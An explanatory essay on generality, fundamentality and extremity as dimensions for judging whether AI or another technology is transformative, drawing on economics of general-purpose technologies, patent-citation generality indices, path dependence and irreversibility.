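# Generality, fundamentality and extremity: three dimensions for judging whether a technology is transformative

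## What are generality, fundamentality and extremity, and what were they meant to settle?

Generality, fundamentality and extremity are three dimensions for describing how much a technology changes a society. A change is more general the more parts of life it reaches, more fundamental the more basic those parts are, and more extreme the larger and faster it is. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, two researchers on AI policy and forecasting, proposed the dimensions in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019, revised 2020). *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, which they published in the journal *Futures* in 2022, kept extremity and generality, which it called "breadth", but dropped fundamentality.

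Generality, fundamentality and extremity were meant to clarify the term "transformative AI". The term refers to AI defined by the size of its effect on society, but people did not agree on how large that effect had to be.

### One word for three amounts of change

By 2019 people were using "transformative" to mean at least three different things. In business, it described what AI was already doing to companies, as in the *AI Transformation Playbook* that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng published for executives in 2018. Some writers on AI policy meant change like that brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine. Others meant change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI, even if one said it was already transforming the world and the other said transformative AI might be decades away.

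Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had this problem after making transformative AI the focus of its AI funding. It published a short note because most people who came across its definition took it to mean something much smaller. It attributed the misreading partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far more modest change. Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, which is a cautious forecast if the term means a change like the one electricity brought, but a very contentious one, as the organisation acknowledged, if it means another industrial revolution.

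People still use "transformative" loosely. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggests that AI may prove as transformative as steam, electricity and information technology. This comparison combines two quite different amounts of change, because steam power drove the industrial revolution, while electricity and computers are single technologies that spread through the world that revolution had created.

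### Why define AI by its effects?

The large sense of the term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant than either. Because this left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a system could meet in any of three ways:

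- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

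Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The item about jobs tests what a system can do, so a system could pass it even if employers, laws or habit kept its effects small. He still expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Karnofsky started from effects because Open Philanthropy, as a funder, compares causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, which does not depend on whether a machine has consciousness or emotions. The older terms all define AI by comparison with people. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and "high-level machine intelligence" means one that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. He worried that such terms would leave out important systems. An AI that could read the scientific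 literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, and still be unable to do most of what people do.

Human ability is also a flawed yardstick for AI. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* gives the example of an image generator that produced a photorealistic horse in seconds but gave it five legs. No human illustrator would work that fast or make that mistake. A machine that matched people at everything would far exceed them at much of it because of its memory and speed, so "human-level" would be a poor description. The article acknowledges that dropping the comparison has a drawback, because a system we know only by its effects is much harder to picture.

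Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, a concept that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into growth theory in the 1990s. Such a technology has much room to improve, and people come to use it widely and in many ways. It also has many spillovers, meaning that it makes inventions possible in other industries. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs were spreading, then returned to its old growth rate, from a higher level, once the market was saturated. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, add that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. The felt-tipped pen has many uses but doesn't qualify, because a pencil or a ballpoint can replace it.

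Bekar and his co-authors define general-purpose technologies by features of the technology and deliberately leave out its effects on the economy as a whole. Lasers qualify on these criteria because they are used in observatories, shops and hospitals and have made many other inventions possible, yet they fitted into the existing economy without causing upheaval. "As transformative as a general-purpose technology" therefore does not specify any particular amount of change, because the class includes both electricity and the laser.

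The agricultural revolution began about 10,000 years ago, when people who had lived by hunting and gathering took up farming. The industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, replaced hand production with machines. Karnofsky credits both with "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". No single invention is known to have caused either one alone, though the domestication of plants set off the first and the steam engine set off the second. The industrial revolution began gradually. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid productivity growth in the short run. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes a general-purpose technology from a "revolutionary technology", which brings a larger change.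 He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as the former and could also become the latter.

### The three dimensions

Separate names help, but they leave unclear in what sense the industrial revolution was a bigger change than the spread of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose three dimensions for comparing such changes: generality, fundamentality and extremity.

**Generality** is the degree to which a change affects many different aspects of life and society. Electricity is highly general. A city-wide power cut stops lifts, fridges, card payments and traffic lights, which have almost nothing in common except that they need electricity.

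**Fundamentality** is the degree to which a change reaches the basic ways people live, work and organise. The family car has one use, moving people about, but it let households live miles from where they worked. Suburbs grew as a result, which changed where people shopped and sent their children to school, and the shape of whole cities.

**Extremity** is how large a change is over a short period. Most households that took holiday pictures on film in 2000 had stopped buying film by 2010, and the companies that made and developed it lost nearly their whole market. Few people outside photography had to change how they lived.

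The film example scores high on extremity but low on generality and fundamentality, and mixed cases like this are why there is more than one dimension. A consultant who says that AI is transforming retail is claiming a change that may be extreme within one industry. An economist who compares AI with electricity is claiming generality. Karnofsky's definition requires a high degree of all three. Once they each specify which dimensions they mean and to what degree, they can find out whether they disagree about AI or only about the meaning of "transformative".

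Extremity combines size and speed in a single dimension, although a large change can be slow. The agricultural revolution, for example, was enormous but took thousands of years. Karnofsky had asked how many people a development affects and how deeply, but none of the three dimensions measures the number of people affected. Generality measures how many aspects of life a change affects, so a change to every aspect of life in one small country would score very high on it, while a vaccine that reached a billion people but altered one part of their lives would not.

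### Two signs that a transformation has happened

In their 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also proposed two indicators, which are signs that transformative change has happened at all, rather than dimensions along which one change can exceed another. The first is irreversibility or lock-in, where lock-in means depending so strongly on a path already taken that switching becomes extremely hard. The second is an anomalous pattern in measures of human progress, such as income or life expectancy breaking away from its earlier trend.

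Open Philanthropy's note shows such a pattern in a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that follows the industrial revolution is much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. Over that timescale, even events that dominated people's lives at the time are barely visible.

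A break of this kind is strong evidence, but it appears late. Crafts found that steam and electricity had big effects on productivity only after a substantial lag. Open Philanthropy suggests in a footnote that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. An observer in 1810 with all six charts would have seen little sign of that impact. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence about whether a transformation is under way.

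Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called irreversibility the feature most critical to the notion of transformative change. A change such as the spread of electric power counts as transformative only if society could not go back. They then used the three dimensions, how general, fundamental and extreme the change is, to describe how transformative it is and in what way. Anomalous curves can help show that a change is transformative, but they are not required.

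This makes irreversibility both a sign and a condition, which are hard to reconcile. Smoke is a useful sign of fire even though some fires burn without it, but one good counterexample is enough to refute a condition. In the later version, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included "practically irreversible" in their definition of transformative AI, along with a requirement about how much of society the change must reach, so it is fair to test irreversibility as a condition.

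### Does a transformation have to be irreversible?

In the later version, a change is practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The idea comes from Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), which defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". On his account, reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. The three variables that matter are how long the impacts last, how much it would cost to revoke them, and whether anything could substitute for what was lost. Whether a substitute exists depends on what people value. If a council fells an avenue of old oaks, new trees will make up for the loss in a few decades for people who valued the shade, but not for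 people who valued those particular oaks.

The word "practically" puts the threshold somewhat short of Verbruggen's absolute end. An absolute threshold would exclude the agricultural revolution, because no law of physics prevents a return to hunting and gathering. The agricultural revolution passes the practical test because wild food could support only a small fraction of the people now alive, and no group, however determined, could take a modern society back to hunting and gathering without catastrophe.

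The keyboard is a harder case. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how QWERTY, the layout that most English-language keyboards still use, came to dominate. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The bars that carried the letters tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the arms manufacturer, completed the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines, and better layouts existed. The rival "Ideal" keyboard had ten letters in its home row that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s, just when new mechanisms had solved the jamming problem, the industry was standardising on QWERTY.

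David's explanation begins with touch typing. It arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Employers gained more from a typewriter if typists already knew its layout, and typists gained more from their training if employers already owned matching machines. Each new QWERTY typist also made the system a little cheaper for its other users. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David calls these three features technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the quasi-irreversibility of investment. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* applies the same conditions to railway gauges. New lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when the engineers preferred another.

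The mathematics can be shown with an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with one red ball for QWERTY and one blue ball for a rival, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. In this simple version, the share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. David relies on a more general version with unbounded increasing returns, in which the advantage of being ahead keeps growing and the share of one colour converges to 100 per cent with probability one. Nobody can say beforehand which colour it will be, and a few chance early draws strongly influence the result.

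QWERTY is about as locked in as a standard can be, but it has hardly transformed anything. With a different layout, people would have written much the same letters in much the same offices. The 2019 wording treats irreversibility and lock-in as a single indicator, which would wrongly suggest that QWERTY was transformative.

The later wording deals with it better, because a motivated group could get rid of QWERTY. David reports that the US Navy retrained typists on the Dvorak layout in the 1940s and found that the gain in efficiency would repay the cost within their first ten days back at full-time work. By the time he was writing, the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that converted the keyboard to Dvorak. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence for Dvorak's superiority, but if they are right, the point is even stronger, because people keep QWERTY for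 lack of a good reason to switch rather than because they can't. Railway gauges can also be changed. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed on a date and moved thousands of miles of track to a new gauge in about two days.

That answers the keyboard objection, but it does not make the condition sufficient. The extinction of the dodo is completely irreversible, at the far end of Verbruggen's scale, yet nobody thinks it transformed human society. A defender could exclude it because it scores close to zero on all three dimensions, but then the dimensions are helping to decide whether a change is transformative, and not only how transformative it is. The two-step procedure therefore needs a minimum score in its second step, which the 2019 scheme does not specify.

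Whether a change must be irreversible to count as transformative depends on how one uses the word. During the Second World War, Britain introduced rationing, conscripted labour, evacuated children from its cities and turned much of its industry over to munitions. These changes were broad, reached the basics of daily life and came within a few years, but most were gone a decade after the war. Plenty of people would call that a transformation while it lasted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would have to say that only the parts that stayed were transformative. Ordinary usage does not support that restriction, but it is reasonable for their purposes, since governments have to think much harder in advance about mistakes they cannot reverse.

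The condition also needs more detail before anyone can apply it. It has to concern the change a technology brings, not the device itself. Bekar and his co-authors count the three-masted sailing ship as a general-purpose technology, and it has almost completely disappeared, but the marine insurance and joint-stock companies that grew with it have not. The condition also has to specify a group, because a household can disconnect from the electricity grid even if its country cannot. Finally, it has to specify a period, because resources and knowledge change. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility*, a systematic review of environmental and ecological research, distinguishes a categorical use of "irreversible", for a final end, from a relative use that holds only on the scale of time or space that interests the researcher. Practical irreversibility is relative in this sense. Gruetzemacher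 and Whittlestone give the example of colonialism, whose economic effects have looked locked in for many nations, and which sufficiently advanced AI might either undo or entrench further. A change can therefore be practically irreversible for two centuries, until somebody invents a way to reverse it.

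## How can the generality of a technology be measured?

Since the 1990s, economists trying to identify general-purpose technologies have measured something close to generality. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar argued in *Economic Transformations* (2005) that the concept of a general-purpose technology is useful only if people can tell which technologies it covers. Researchers have tried to identify them using patents, job adverts and surveys of firms.

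### Three tests, of which one concerns breadth

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition supplies three tests: whether a technology is pervasive, whether it keeps improving, and whether it spawns innovations in other industries. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau explain pervasiveness as spreading to most sectors.

Only pervasiveness resembles generality as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used the word in 2019. DNA sequencing has become vastly cheaper and has led to many new tests and drugs, but most of its uses are in biology and medicine. The light bulb, by contrast, spread to almost every workplace because, as Baily and colleagues point out, nearly all human labour needs lighting, but it led to far fewer inventions than electricity as a whole.

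A technology becomes more general by improving and by spawning other innovations. Chips, for example, had to become very cheap before manufacturers put them in toys. Tests of improvement and spawning therefore help to predict how general a technology will be, but they do not measure how general it is now.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar also distinguished between two kinds of breadth, having many different uses and being widely used, according to *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017; "GPT" means general-purpose technology). The light bulb, for example, is used everywhere but for one purpose, while electricity lights rooms, drives motors and carries messages.

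### The generality index

Most attempts to measure pervasiveness rely on patents, because patent offices classify every invention by technology and record which earlier patents it builds on. A citation to an earlier patent identifies knowledge that the new invention uses but its applicant cannot claim. Applicants must by law disclose such knowledge, though the examiner decides the final list of citations. If inventors in many fields cite a patent, it has probably been useful in many fields.

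Manuel Trajtenberg, Adam Jaffe and Rebecca Henderson turned this idea into an index in 1997. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, used it to search for general-purpose technologies. The formula is:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is the share of a patent's later citations that comes from one technology class. To calculate G, one squares these shares, adds them up and subtracts the sum from 1. G is the probability that two citations come from different classes, if one picks them at random and puts the first back before picking the second. A patent whose citations all come from one class scores 0, and a patent whose citations are spread thinly over many classes scores close to 1.

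Suppose a patent has 40 citations, ten each from chemistry, textiles, medicine and printing. Each field's share is 0.25, and the square of each share is 0.0625. The four squares add up to 0.25, so G is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a patent has 200 citations, 170 from chemistry and ten from each of the other three fields. The shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The sum of their squares is 0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025 = 0.73, so G is 0.27.

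These could be the same patent at two dates. If many chemists cited it after the first count and nobody else did, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.27 even though no field had stopped using it. G measures how evenly the citations are spread, so a technology can lose generality on this index by becoming very popular in one field. G is therefore an imperfect measure of generality in the 2019 sense, which concerns how many parts of life a change reaches. Counting the classes would give four at both dates, but a single stray citation would then count for as much as 170, so it is safer to look at both figures.

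The index is also biased against patents with few citations. A patent with one citation always scores 0, and a patent with two can score at most 0.5. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. The correction removes the bias on average, but the scores of patents with few citations remain very erratic. For example, a patent with two citations can only have a corrected score of 0 or 1.

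Citations take years to accumulate, which is a serious problem for judging a young technology. Hall and Trajtenberg estimate that a patent receives, within six years of its application, over half of the citations it will ever get. In their data, average generality fell steeply for patents from about 1993 onwards, but only because inventors had had less time to cite them.

### Why the result depends on the classes

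If the patent office splits chemistry, textiles, medicine and printing into two classes each, and the 40 citations divide evenly among the eight, each share falls to 0.125. G then rises from 0.75 to 0.875, though the invention and its uses have not changed. The highest possible score with n classes is 1 − 1/n, so it also rises when classes are split.

Hall and Trajtenberg found this problem in the American patent classification, which had about 400 main classes. It divided organic chemistry among many classes that they considered "essentially the same large class", while some branches of physics had only one. An invention used only by chemists could therefore look general, unlike an equally specialised one in physics. The index would be fair only if all classes were equally distant from one another.

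Hall and Trajtenberg tried five ways of grouping patents into classes, ranging from 36 broad categories to about 1,200 narrow ones. Two of them sorted patents by industry, which suits pervasiveness better because pervasiveness is about how many industries use a technology. But that sorting relied on judgements that Canadian patent examiners had made between 1990 and 1993, before many software or internet patents existed, so it worked badly for the technologies that mattered most. A better remedy, which Hall and Trajtenberg suggested for future work, is to give less weight to citations between classes that often cite each other. Twenty citations from neighbouring branches of chemistry would then add little to a chemical patent's generality score.

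Even with these faults, their search produced sensible results. They started with the 780 most-cited of nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They kept those that ranked in the top fifth for generality, for the generality of the patents citing them, and for growth in their patent class. Twenty remained, and 18 concerned information and communication technology, mainly software and internet commerce. The other two covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment.

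The stitches patent shows that a patent can pass such a filter without having much to do with a general-purpose technology. The 18 patents are also weaker evidence of breadth than they look. Data processing dominated the fastest-growing patent classes throughout the period, so a filter that required fast growth was bound to favour computing.

### Electricity as a check on the measures

In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to electricity in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* They studied patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. Electrical patents were growing faster than any other category, but Moser and Nicholas rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

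This was a problem for the concept, since electricity is its standard example. Petralia replied that the measures might be at fault. If a new thermometer shows 80°C in boiling water at sea level, the thermometer is probably wrong. In his view, citation measures had also failed to give a picture of information technology that fitted the theory. He argued that if the two best-known examples cannot pass, either no technology can meet the criteria or patents are a poor way to test whether one does.

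Citations in particular may be a poor measure of generality. Computerised citation records begin only in 1975, so a study that relies on them judges a patent from the 1920s by what inventors cited half a century later. By then electricity was so ordinary that the designer of a dishwasher had no reason to cite an early motor. Petralia gives the example of a tape recorder patented by the Ampex Corporation in 1960. It contained many electrical components, but the patent cited only earlier work in communications and mechanics, so a count of citations would not show that the machine used electricity.

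Petralia therefore used patents from the period between 1850 and 1930, when electrical and electronic patents rose from about 1 per cent of all American patents to almost 10 per cent. To measure pervasiveness, he searched the text of patents in all the other technology classes for electrical vocabulary. It appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of those classes in 1850 and in more than 80 per cent by the end of the 1930s. Finally, he counted how many other classes appeared together with electrical ones on the same patent, as a sign that inventors were combining electricity with other technologies. Electrical classes appeared with few others at first, but by the early 1920s they appeared with more than mechanical or chemical classes did.

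Each of these measures needs checking, because someone who already knows that electricity should pass can keep changing the measures until it does. The 80 per cent figure has no comparison, because Petralia ran the word search only for electricity. A search for "steel" or "rubber" might have found them in just as many classes. The count of combinations does compare technologies, but it slightly favours electricity, which has only 54 classes of its own, against about 120 for mechanical technology, and so has more classes outside its own to combine with. That advantage was the same throughout, however, so it cannot explain electricity's rise from a narrow start. The rise is the best evidence in the study, and it suggests that Moser and Nicholas's rejection of electricity owes more to their method than to electricity itself.

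Other economists have used productivity to judge whether a technology is general. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) reports productivity gains in Swedish industries that put electricity to several uses, while *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* reports no general boost across five countries. But productivity measures the size of a technology's effect, which can be large even when the effect is narrow.

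### Which patents count as AI?

Researchers roughly agreed on which patents were electrical, but they identify AI patents in different ways. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four published methods, using patents the United States granted from 1990 to 2019. One searches the text for keywords such as "neural network", and another looks for citations to scientific papers on AI. The third, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), combines keywords with patent classes. For the fourth, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) trained a machine-learning classifier.

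| Method | AI patents | G, broadest classes | G, finest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Scientific citations | 178,004 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The four methods of identifying AI patents give very different results. Together they pick out about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of these, or 1.37 per cent, appear in all four sets. AI made up from 3 to 17 per cent of the patents granted in 2019, depending on the method.

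Hötte and colleagues nonetheless think all four sets look like a general-purpose technology, since each grows, draws citations from many fields and combines with many others. The smallest set has the highest generality and the largest set the lowest. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, pointed out that anyone who wanted AI to look like a strong general-purpose technology could get that result by choosing keywords.

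The choice of classes matters even more. Switching between definitions of AI changes G by at most 0.08 on the broadest classes, while switching from the broadest classes to the finest raises G by at least 0.16 under every definition. A score of 0.95 for AI therefore means very little unless we know how many classes were used and what other technologies scored on the same classes.

Another difficulty is that a group of patents can score high on the index even if each patent in it is specialised. If four patents are each cited by a single field, and the four fields are different, each patent scores 0 but the group scores 0.75. In the 2022 version, the researchers calculated G for each group as a whole. All American patents together cover every field, so they scored higher than the AI patents did, which seems absurd if AI is unusually general. When Hötte and colleagues instead counted how many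 classes cite each patent, the average AI patent was cited by more classes than the average patent overall.

A high score for AI as a group could therefore mean that AI is one very versatile technology, or that "AI" is a label for many specialised ones. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, object to calling AI a general-purpose technology for a similar reason. They argue that economists devised the concept for individual technologies, and that AI is more like a growing infrastructure of algorithms, data and computing power. They distinguish the "largeness" of AI from the pervasiveness of a single device.

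Part of their case is now out of date. In 2021 they could describe most neural networks as tied to one task, such as recognising images or processing language. A single generative model can now write letters, computer code and mathematical proofs, so individual models are versatile, as well as the broader category. Their point about infrastructure still holds, since such a model depends on data centres and chips. But electricity also depends on power stations and wires, and few economists consider it less general for that reason.

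### Job adverts and surveys

Patents record what inventors build, which may differ greatly from what people use. Job adverts are better evidence of use. Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used them in *Could Machine Learning Be a General-Purpose Technology?*, reasoning that firms adopting a technology look for people who can work with it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, cite that study as evidence that adverts in a variety of industries mention AI. They leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of information technology, one part of a broader technology of data science, or none of these.

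Baily and his co-authors found AI skills in about 4 per cent of American job adverts. The share had been no more than 2 per cent until around 2017, so most of the increase came before generative AI was of much practical use. The low share doesn't necessarily mean that AI is narrowly used, because the easier a technology is to use, the less reason employers have to mention it. Few adverts for office jobs list electrical skills, although every office uses electricity. It would be more useful to know how evenly the 4 per cent is spread across industries. The information sector has a much higher share than the rest.

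Surveys measure use directly, but their results depend heavily on the question. Baily and his co-authors compare a US Census Bureau survey, which found about 9 per cent of firms using AI, with one by the consultancy McKinsey, which found 72 per cent. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample, mostly small firms, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey's respondents came mainly from large corporations and could answer yes if AI helped with any business function, including marketing, so the two figures can both be right. A third survey, of American workers, found that 40 per cent had used generative AI, which suggests that many of them used it without their managers' knowledge or worked in a few large firms.

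People may also use AI without knowing it. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers can embed AI in almost any technology, which makes its pervasiveness especially hard to measure. Someone whose bank blocks a suspicious payment may have benefited from AI but still answer "no" when asked in a survey whether they use it.

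### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Two assessments in 2025 applied the three tests to generative AI. The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) reviewed theory and early evidence. It concluded that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as a general-purpose technology, and that it appears to be pervasive, to improve continuously and to spawn innovation.

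Patent citations provide some evidence of a technology's generality. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, more than 80 per cent of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 received a citation within three years, and the citing patents came from more fields than the originals. The citation rate shows that the patents were useful, but possibly only to a single industry. The spread across fields is more relevant, but it is easy to achieve because a patent usually belongs to only a few fields, and a handful of citations is enough to exceed that number.

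Baily and his co-authors classify inventions by how they affect productivity. They use the light bulb as an example of an invention with a one-off effect and the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, as an example of a general-purpose technology. Manufacturers had driven their machines from a central engine through belts and shafts. With a dynamo, wires and motors, they could place each machine where the work required it, so they redesigned the factory as well as its power supply. Further inventions of this kind, together with improvements to the technology itself, keep productivity growing for longer.

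Baily and his co-authors use the microscope to represent "inventions of methods of invention", which make research more efficient by improving how researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work. They expect these inventions to raise productivity growth for a sustained period, because more efficient research leads to more inventions of every sort. Crafts had earlier described such an invention as central to the industrial revolution.

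They conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their evidence for continuing improvement is strong, because the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The evidence for pervasiveness is more mixed. They found people using or testing generative AI in all four sectors they examined closely (finance, health care, information and electricity generation), but four sectors are a small part of an economy. They also acknowledge that a large majority of firms still saw no use for AI in their business.

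The microscope is the most interesting of the three for the study of generality, because so few people other than specialists ever used one. In a survey of firms in 1900, very few would have reported owning one. Yet it helped scientists establish that germs cause disease, which changed surgery, water supply, food production and handwashing.

### Possible use, actual use and social effect

Breadth can therefore mean how many uses a technology could have, how many it does have, or how many parts of life it changes. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition, as quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, concerns possible use, since it describes technologies with "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors". Surveys and job adverts concern actual use. Patent citations fall in between, since they show that inventors in a field found a use for something, but not that anyone bought the result.

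A technology can have possible uses for a long time before anyone takes them up. Hall and Trajtenberg found a Siemens patent on computer architecture from 1976 that had almost no citations until after it expired in 1994, when it began to collect more than 200. Its possible uses were much the same just before and just after it expired, but a measure of breadth based on citations would have captured almost none of them for 18 years.

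Counting a technology's actual uses also doesn't reliably measure its effect on society. The zip fastener is found on trousers, suitcases, tents and sofa cushions, but it has barely changed how people live. The contraceptive pill has one main use, and a patent office would classify it as a drug. Yet it affected how long women stayed in education, which careers they entered, when people married and how many children they had.

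Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use generality to describe a change in society, so measuring it by their definition means measuring the breadth of a technology's social effects. Wide use is neither necessary nor sufficient for broad effects, since the microscope had them without being widely used and the zip is widely used without having had them. A technology that passes the economists' test of pervasiveness is a good candidate for a general change, but researchers still have to check whether that change occurred.

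There is no established index for this, but the patent studies suggest how to build one. Researchers would first fix a list of areas of life, such as work, schooling, health, family life, government and war, so that they could not choose the areas to suit the technology. They would then count the areas that the technology had changed by more than some minimum. They would need the minimum because G depends only on shares, so a technology that made a trivial but equal difference to every area would get the highest possible score. Splitting "health" into surgery, childbirth and old age would raise the count, so they should report results for both a coarse list and a fine one, as Hötte and colleagues did with patent classes.

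Anyone counting the areas of life that a technology has changed would also have to decide how much of each change to credit to the technology. Suburbs needed cars, but they also needed roads and mortgages. Even a perfect count would treat all areas as equally important, so a change in how people spend their holidays would count as much as a change in how they earn a living.

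## What makes a change fundamental, and is that a separate dimension?

Fundamentality could give work more weight than holidays, because people's holidays depend on their work far more than the reverse. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used the term in two senses in 2019.

In the first sense, a change is fundamental if it affects "basic aspects of how people live", such as how they get food, earn a living or raise children. In the second sense, it is fundamental if it affects the basics of a particular domain, even if few people are involved in it. The change that chess programs made to professional chess is fundamental only in the second sense, because every serious player now prepares with one but few people play professionally.

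Nuclear weapons, one of the examples in the 2019 paper, are harder to place. They changed how great powers decide whether to go to war, so they are fundamental in the second sense. It is doubtful that they are fundamental in the first sense, because most people in 1960 worked, ate and brought up their children much as they would have without the bomb. Nuclear weapons did put everyone's survival at risk, and survival is arguably the most basic aspect of life, but counting a danger as a change in how people live stretches the definition.

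### How fundamentality disappeared

In the 2020 and 2022 versions, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone required transformative change to be practically irreversible at every level, and used breadth and extremity to tell the levels apart. AI is narrowly transformative if it irreversibly changes one domain, such as warfare, transformative if it does so "across all of society", and radically transformative if it brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not seem to have published a reason for dropping fundamentality.

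The later text still uses "fundamental" in both senses. It uses the first when it says that electricity and the internal combustion engine "have not alone changed the nature of civilization in the same fundamental way" as agriculture, and the second when it says that nuclear weapons "fundamentally changed the calculus of great power conflicts".

There are good reasons to drop fundamentality as a separate dimension. Researchers can at least try to count the areas of life that a change affects, but to measure how fundamental the change is, they would have to rank those areas. Most people would rank food above entertainment, but they would disagree about whether religion is more basic than transport, and the right answer could be different for a monk and a lorry driver.

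Fundamentality also overlaps with generality and extremity, the two dimensions that the later version kept. The first sense overlaps with generality, since an aspect of life is basic partly because other aspects depend on it. Farming, for example, changed where people lived and what they owned as well as what they ate. The second sense overlaps with extremity, because a change to the basics of warfare is a very large change in warfare. The later version accordingly describes nuclear weapons as having "an extreme impact on a narrow yet important part" of life.

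But the word "important" in that description is also the best argument for keeping fundamentality, because neither breadth nor extremity measures how much a domain matters. The collapse of the market for photographic film was extreme and narrow, and probably no group could restore that market to its old size. If a change in any domain counts, digital cameras were narrowly transformative, just as nuclear weapons were. People who find that absurd think warfare matters more than photography.

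Household appliances raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), the economist Carlota Perez traces a long series of them, from the refrigerator and washing machine to the electric can-opener and electric carving knife. The washing machine and the carving knife each changed one household chore, so they would score the same on a count of chores. But washing by hand could take a whole day every week, while carving a joint of meat takes a few minutes.

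Extremity cannot always substitute for fundamentality, because it also depends on speed. Judged by extremity alone, the slow spread of farming would rank below many fads.

The overlap alone doesn't justify dropping fundamentality. Height and weight tend to rise together, but doctors record both because some people are tall and thin. Likewise, fundamentality is worth keeping if some technologies have effects that are broad but shallow, or narrow but deep.

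### Plastics: broad but shallow?

Plastics are a plausible example of a broad but shallow change. They are in bottles, window frames, carpets, toothbrushes, fishing nets and clothes. In most of these uses they replaced glass, wood, wool or metal, and people went on doing much the same things, such as pouring milk from a bottle at breakfast.

Perez would probably object, because she gives disposable plastics as an example of a technology that changed culture. People who had washed and mended things began to throw them away. Disposable nappies, which are largely plastic, saved parents a lot of laundry, and disposable syringes helped hospitals prevent infection. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce Robert Ayres's list of five technological transformations, and the fourth, which he dates from 1930 to 1950, includes advances in synthetic materials.

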